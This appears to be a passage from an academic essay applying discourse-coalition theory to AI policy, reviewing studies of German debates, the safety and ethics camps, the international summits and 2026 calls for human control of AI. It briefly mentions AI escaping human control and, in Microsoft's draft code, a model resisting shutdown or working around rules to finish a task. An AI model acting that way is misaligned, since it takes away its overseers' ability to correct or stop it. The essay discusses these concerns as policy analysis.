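In *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024) applied discourse network analysis to AI policy in Germany from November 2017 to November 2019, the year before and the year after its national AI strategy. They first searched 4,038 documents for words associated with standard policy issues, such as health, labor and technology. They then hand-coded 6,421 statements from all the parliamentary speeches and consultation comments, but from only 281 randomly chosen newspaper articles.

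| Source | Documents | Hand-coded statements | Correlation of its issues with those in the national strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches in the Bundestag, the federal parliament | 356 | 2,081 | 0.51 |
| Comments in the government's consultation | 817 | 3,762 | 0.90 |
| Articles in two national newspapers | 2,865 | 578 | 0.77 |

Most actors treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation, and connected it with government operations, international cooperation and the economy. Consumer protection, labor and education received less attention overall. In parliament, every party linked AI to technology and commerce, but each also added its own issues. The Greens raised the environment and transportation, the far-right AfD raised crime, and the Left raised civil rights and social welfare. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats stayed closer to the national strategy, which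 their government had written.

Ministries followed a similar pattern. The health ministry talked about AI in health, and the transportation ministry about AI in transportation. The chancellery and the labor and economics ministries linked technology to a wider range of issues. This evidence is thinner than the rest, because Lemke and colleagues could observe the full range of ministries only in newspapers, which supplied less than a tenth of the coded statements.

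In the consultation, companies, business associations and scientists linked AI to technology and commerce. They did not strongly oppose citizen groups, which mostly focused on other policy fields, so the two sides talked past each other. The consultation closely matched the strategy, but some of the match was probably inevitable because these participants were commenting on parts of the strategy itself. The match may therefore not show that the government listened to them.

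Lemke and colleagues conclude that the German debate was fragmented and that the government had limited control over it. They did not identify discourse coalitions and could not have done so from their data, because they coded who spoke about which issue but not whether the speaker supported or rejected a particular claim.

The data are also old by the standards of this debate, ending three years before the release of ChatGPT and well before the European Union adopted its AI Act. The study's categories come from a general scheme for comparing political agendas, which has no category for catastrophic risk from AI. The focus on innovation is good evidence of how German institutions first received AI, but not of how they are divided over it now.

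### Coding with language models

Hand-coding thousands of statements is slow, so several recent projects have used language models instead. In *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure*, Wang and Zhang (2026) used one to code 4,323 public comments and other records about two technical standards that let AI agents work together. An open community of Ethereum developers was drafting one standard, while a committee of large companies governed the other, which Google had started. The study is about the governance of technical standards rather than AI risk policy, but researchers could code hearings or consultations the same way.

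The model labeled each record's argument type and stance, and another automated step assigned the record to one of 19 themes. Wang and Zhang then linked participants who took the same side on a theme. About 15 percent of possible pairs of participants were linked in the Ethereum discussion, compared with 8 percent in the corporate one.

These themes are much broader than the claims Leifeld recommends coding. Two people who support rival security proposals could both be coded as positive on "Trust & Security" and count as allies. The calculation also counts someone who wants to modify a proposal as a partial supporter, although in politics requesting changes can be a way to block it.

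To check the labels, Wang and Zhang also had three other models code the records. Agreement on stance among the four models was moderate, with a kappa of 0.58 for the Ethereum records and 0.53 for the corporate ones. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.) Two of the models gave nearly the same answers when they coded the records again, but a model can make the same mistake each time. People checked the affiliations of the 109 most important contributors, but Wang and Zhang report no comparison of the models' stance labels with human coding.

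Wang and Zhang also repeated the analysis with more Ethereum discussions. The Ethereum network again had denser agreement, but this time it was also the better connected of the two. The largest connected group grew from 33 to 92 percent of participants in the Ethereum network and shrank from 53 to 29 percent in the corporate one. Wang and Zhang attribute this to the companies making decisions in private calls and forums. That may explain why the corporate network is fragmented, but not why it became more fragmented, since both analyses used the same corporate records.

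*Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) presents a way to find political claims in social media posts without a fixed list, which could help researchers choose concepts. In *Actors, Frames and Arguments* (2026), a study of climate coverage in financial news, language models identified actors, stances, frames and arguments better than smaller models trained for the task. That is encouraging, but climate policy has a long-established vocabulary. A researcher studying AI policy would still need to have people who know the debate code a sample of statements, including difficult ones like the rights group's remark about catastrophe, and then compare their labels with the model's.

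## Whether AI safety, AI ethics and innovation are rival coalitions

No published study appears to have tested whether the AI safety, AI ethics and innovation camps are discourse coalitions in Hajer's sense. Fourie's *Deciding How to Respond* (2025) proposes a procedure for officials deciding whether to regulate an AI system. It cites Hajer among several scholars who treat policymaking as structured argument rather than a technical exercise, but does not study any camps. Evidence therefore has to come from research that uses other concepts, and most of it covers only one of the three parts of Hajer's definition.

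Researchers disagree on how many camps there are. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues distinguish four narratives about generative AI, according to the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024). Schiff, in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, treats economic, geopolitical and ethical frames as the most prominent in US policy, which leaves catastrophic risk without a category of its own. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, divides the debate differently again and has no label for the ethics camp. The division into safety, ethics and innovation camps is therefore an assumption to test, and other starting points would be reasonable.

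### Three founding texts

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, come closest to comparing the three camps. They analyze sociotechnical imaginaries rather than storylines, comparing one manifesto-like text for each camp on four dimensions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, represents existential risk proponents. Marc Andreessen represents "accelerationists," who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works with communities that AI has harmed, represents critical scholars.

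| Dimension | MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Superintelligent AI disempowers or kills humanity unless people stop it | Growth and abundance, if regulators stay out of the way | Technology that serves marginalized communities, who may also refuse it |
| Social order | Governments should act together | Markets and entrepreneurs should lead | Communities should share authorship and receive pay for taking part |
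| Science and technology | A source of progress that could escape human direction | The solution to every material problem | A political activity that should follow community needs |
| Room for human choice | A narrow window before control is lost | Little, since only free markets bring prosperity | Inequality persists unless people organize against it |

Each text contains a problem, a culprit and a remedy, so the comparison is good evidence that three different accounts are in circulation. Oldenburg and Papyshev also find that all three assume the future is fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy. This fits MIRI and Andreessen better than DAIR. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that DAIR explicitly rejects determinism, and DAIR's warning that institutions will reproduce inequality unless people change them is no more fatalistic than most political arguments.

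One text per group cannot show that a coalition exists, because a coalition requires other actors to repeat the account in some identifiable setting. The storyline found also depends on which text is chosen. MIRI wants a global "off switch" for AI development. Britain's AI Security Institute also works on catastrophic risks but, as Oldenburg and Papyshev note, accepts that more powerful models will arrive. If they had chosen the institute's research agenda to represent concern about catastrophe, they would have found a storyline about a danger that experts can study and manage.

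Andreessen is an equally doubtful representative of the technology industry. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded 14 texts that influential AI leaders published between 2017 and 2025 for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language sustains power, rather than Hajer's approach, and found a broad range of positions that became more polarized after the release of ChatGPT.

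Oldenburg and Papyshev say that they do not explain how these ideas reach policymakers. Hajer would look for that explanation in practices, so their study does not address the hardest part of his definition.

### Who works with whom

The evidence about actors is better, at least for researchers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller used 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model to select 6,442 relevant papers from 102,329 published at twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025. About 45 percent of the selected papers contained only safety keywords, 46 percent only ethics keywords and less than 10 percent both. They then mapped co-authorship among researchers with more than one paper.

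Their main result is that 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties joined people on the same side. If specialists in two groups of this size had picked co-authors at random, the share would have been about half. But 51 percent of the 4,564 authors in the network were "mixed," meaning their papers contained both kinds of keyword, and the result depends on how the calculation treated them.

Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' ties and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' ties stayed within their own group. These two figures give exactly 83.1 percent overall if there are only two kinds of author. For every 100 ties between safety researchers, there would be 77 between ethics researchers and 36 between the two groups, so 177 of the 213 ties would stay within a group. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of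 them to a group. If they left them out, the result describes only specialists and omits the half of the network where the two fields are most likely to meet.

The evidence that a few people connect AI safety and AI ethics is weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1 percent of authors appeared on 58 percent of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of this concentration would exist in the network even without a divide. The distances between authors are more informative, since only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels.

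Members of a discourse coalition need not know each other, so a lack of joint papers cannot prove that two researchers belong to different coalitions. The study is more useful as evidence about practices. Safety researchers typically attack a model to find dangerous failures, while ethics researchers audit systems for bias. They also tend to have different conferences, departments and funders. Each field therefore has its own routines in which its account of AI can seem like common sense.

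Whether the two fields are rivals is less clear. Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training as a sign of common ground. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, cite the same letter as an example of the conflict, because other researchers working on AI's risks objected that it dwelt on speculative dangers and neglected harms that companies were already causing. The second reading is more convincing because the letter led people to state their differences publicly.

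Bristow and colleagues nevertheless think the picture of two camps is mostly a stereotype. They accept that the camps really do differ, above all over how likely AI is to escape human control. People in the safety camp also tend to count benefits and harms across everyone, including future generations, while those in the ethics camp give priority to people who already carry most of the burdens. But both camps doubt that technology companies will act responsibly, and both support many of the same policy proposals. People within each camp also disagree with one another on other questions, such as whether open-source models pose a serious risk and whether AI will soon do most economically useful work.

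This objection counts more against calling the camps advocacy coalitions than against calling them discourse coalitions, whose members can disagree about a great deal. Bristow and colleagues also do not measure how many people hold each combination of views. If people switched storylines and partners from one issue to the next, that would be stronger evidence against fixed coalitions.

Some organizations cooperate across camps. Encode, an AI policy group, joined Americans for Responsible Innovation, the consumer organization Public Citizen and several civic groups in a petition urging a Massachusetts congresswoman not to cosponsor a ban on state AI laws. The petition had more than 3,800 signatures when the groups announced the campaign. A group worried about catastrophe and a group worried about consumer fraud can both want states to keep the power to pass AI laws. But this is coordinated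 action towards one demand, and the groups may well have given different reasons for it.

The side that favors rapid innovation is divided too. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, describes several coalitions on the American right competing for President Trump's attention over AI. Mitchell uses "coalition" in its everyday sense, but the report gives reason not to treat support for Trump, for technology companies and for light regulation as one position.

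Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, offer a useful way to describe relations between safety and ethics researchers. They distinguish four modes:

- Radical confrontation, in which people try to discredit the other side
- Disengagement, in which they refuse to discuss the disagreement
- Compartmentalized coexistence, in which they attend the same events but pursue separate agendas
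- Critical bridging, in which they set out their disagreements and look for problems to work on together

Only the first of these modes clearly amounts to rivalry. Coexistence looks more like the German consultation, where Lemke and colleagues found that business and citizen groups talked past each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend bridging but do not count how often each mode occurs. They compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance in both. Because they collected the ethics papers from ethics conferences and the safety papers mainly from safety organizations, their study can show how the two fields differ and overlap, but not whether the papers would be better grouped into one field or three.

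On this evidence, safety and ethics researchers plausibly form two discourse coalitions, each with its own account of the danger and its own settings. They compete over which danger should come first, but have less reason to compete when the alternative is no regulation. The case for calling the innovation camp a single coalition is the weakest, because commercial interests explain much of both what unites its members and what divides them.

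### Whether one warning crowds out another

The ethics camp's main complaint about the safety camp is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does. If this is true, the two storylines are rivals in the strong sense that each succeeds at the other's expense. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain.

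Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Everyone then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how great their impact would be. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants rated more likely than catastrophe.

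One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read about existential risk rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effect narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

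These experiments measured public concern, but critics are often more worried about policymakers' attention. A survey participant can give both dangers a high score, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a month on one has a month less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, likewise leaves open whether stories about the future affect institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Participants in the experiments also read five headlines only once, which is very different from years of lobbying.

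The AI Now Institute, an American research group on the ethics side of the dispute, maintains that existential risk has often drawn attention away from enacting new rules and enforcing existing ones. The claim is worth testing, but that would require a record of what officials worked on before and after the warnings about existential risk. Funding figures don't settle it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. That figure doesn't show that the donor would otherwise have paid for work on discrimination.

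Some campaigners want to combine the two storylines. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If organizations worried about catastrophe follow this advice, they will use storylines about present harm, and analysts will not be able to tell from their words alone whether they have changed their view of the problem or only their tactics.

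### From Bletchley to Paris

The two international summits of 2023 and 2025 can be used to test which discourse was dominant. The British government organized the first, at Bletchley Park, around the safety of the most advanced general-purpose models. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the event brought long-term risks to the forefront of the discussion. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls it the first high-level international political process to focus on advanced AI models and their safety.

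*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London security think tank RUSI, describes the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit as a pivot to "boosterism" that revealed deep fractures in international governance. The change of name from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" also suggests this pivot.

The Bletchley summit is fairly good evidence that the safety discourse had achieved structuration in 2023, at least among the governments and companies that attended. That structuration had weakened by the Paris summit fifteen months later. This is a short time for officials to change their beliefs about AI, so a change of government in Washington and competition for investment are likelier explanations than persuasion.

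The evidence on institutionalization is more mixed. President Biden's 2023 executive order set special requirements for developers whose models were trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Oldenburg and Papyshev treat this threshold as an example of policy built on the view that more computation means more danger. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Britain kept the institute it had created to test advanced models, but replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name that February.

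The institute later helped bring the older warnings back. In November 2026, it reported that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international action at the same time. An organization can apparently keep an unfashionable storyline available. But Burnham also had a recent event to respond to, since he said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on a British ministry the week before.

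The European Parliament changed much less in the years before Paris. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied its documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that its narratives about AI remained largely the same, even after the release of ChatGPT. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the German research institute CAIS, summarizes these narratives as featuring heroes and beneficiaries, confidence in AI's potential, a belief that politics can govern it, and calls for coordinated regulation. Goldmann and Plümer studied policy narratives, which concern characters and plots, and did not look for discourse coalitions.

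Their finding seems to conflict with *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025), which examines how accounts of risk shifted in EU policy documents and news articles around the release of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. It reports an emphasis on cybersecurity, AI literacy, unequal access to computing power and risks that occur at scale. Both findings can be right, because new dangers can enter a story without changing its plot, which here is that Europe should regulate AI and then benefit from it.

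One would expect this stability if a discourse had become institutionalized. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, after which members of the Parliament had to argue about its categories and amend its clauses. But a legislature has reasons to believe that legislation works, so the Parliament might have told a similar story without the Act. The study also ends before the Paris summit, so it cannot show whether the Parliament resisted the turn towards innovation.

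That turn may have been less of a break for Brussels than it appears. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) studied imaginaries in EU policy from 2019 to 2025 and, as their title *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* suggests, see the EU as sharing the industry's faith in technological solutions. If they are right, the Parliament's plot combined regulation and innovation from the start, and the emphasis could shift without one rival coalition defeating another.

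### "Humans must keep control of AI"

In the autumn of 2026, four very different speakers insisted that people must remain in control of AI. Their statements are a small example of how to tell a coalition from speakers who only share a phrase.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations should rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). China's account of talks between Presidents Trump and Xi said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, which THE Journal described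 in September, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task.

| Speaker | What threatens human control | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Burnham | AI that improves itself without human direction | A G20 agreement in 2027 on oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks |
| Chinese government | The use of AI in military decisions, if the US Treasury secretary's account of the talks is right | No written commitment on military decisions came out of the talks |
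| Pope Leo XIV | People who hand grave decisions to machines, or obscure their own responsibility by giving AI rights | Institutions, especially international ones, that put known ethical principles into practice |
| Microsoft | A model that resists shutdown or works around the rules to complete a task | Rules to guide the development of its own models from 2027 |

Billig advises asking which position a statement opposes. Burnham was arguing against letting developers set the pace of AI, and the Pope against treating AI as a legal person. Microsoft's draft opposes building models that put success at a task above obedience. Hardly anyone campaigns for humans to lose control, so a speaker can use the phrase without conceding anything.

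Burnham and Microsoft come closest to sharing a storyline, because both describe a capable system that people might be unable to direct or stop. They differ over who should be in charge. Microsoft wrote the rules for its own models, while Burnham wants independent checks that would give outsiders some say over companies like Microsoft. The Pope's call for international institutions is compatible with Burnham's plan, but the danger the Pope described can arise even with a simple program, when a judge or a general defers to it.

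For now, this is a shared phrase and weak evidence of structuration, since a government, a church and a technology company all found it worth saying. None of the four has yet had to defend a common account of the problem in the same setting. Negotiations over the G20 agreement could provide that setting for governments, who would have to decide who may shut a system down, who checks that it can be shut down and what happens to a developer who refuses. If they answer these questions in similar terms and then build the answers into inspections, a discourse coalition may be forming. If the phrase stays in use only because they leave the questions open, it will resemble the "political fudge" that Rydin's deep green writer saw in sustainable development.
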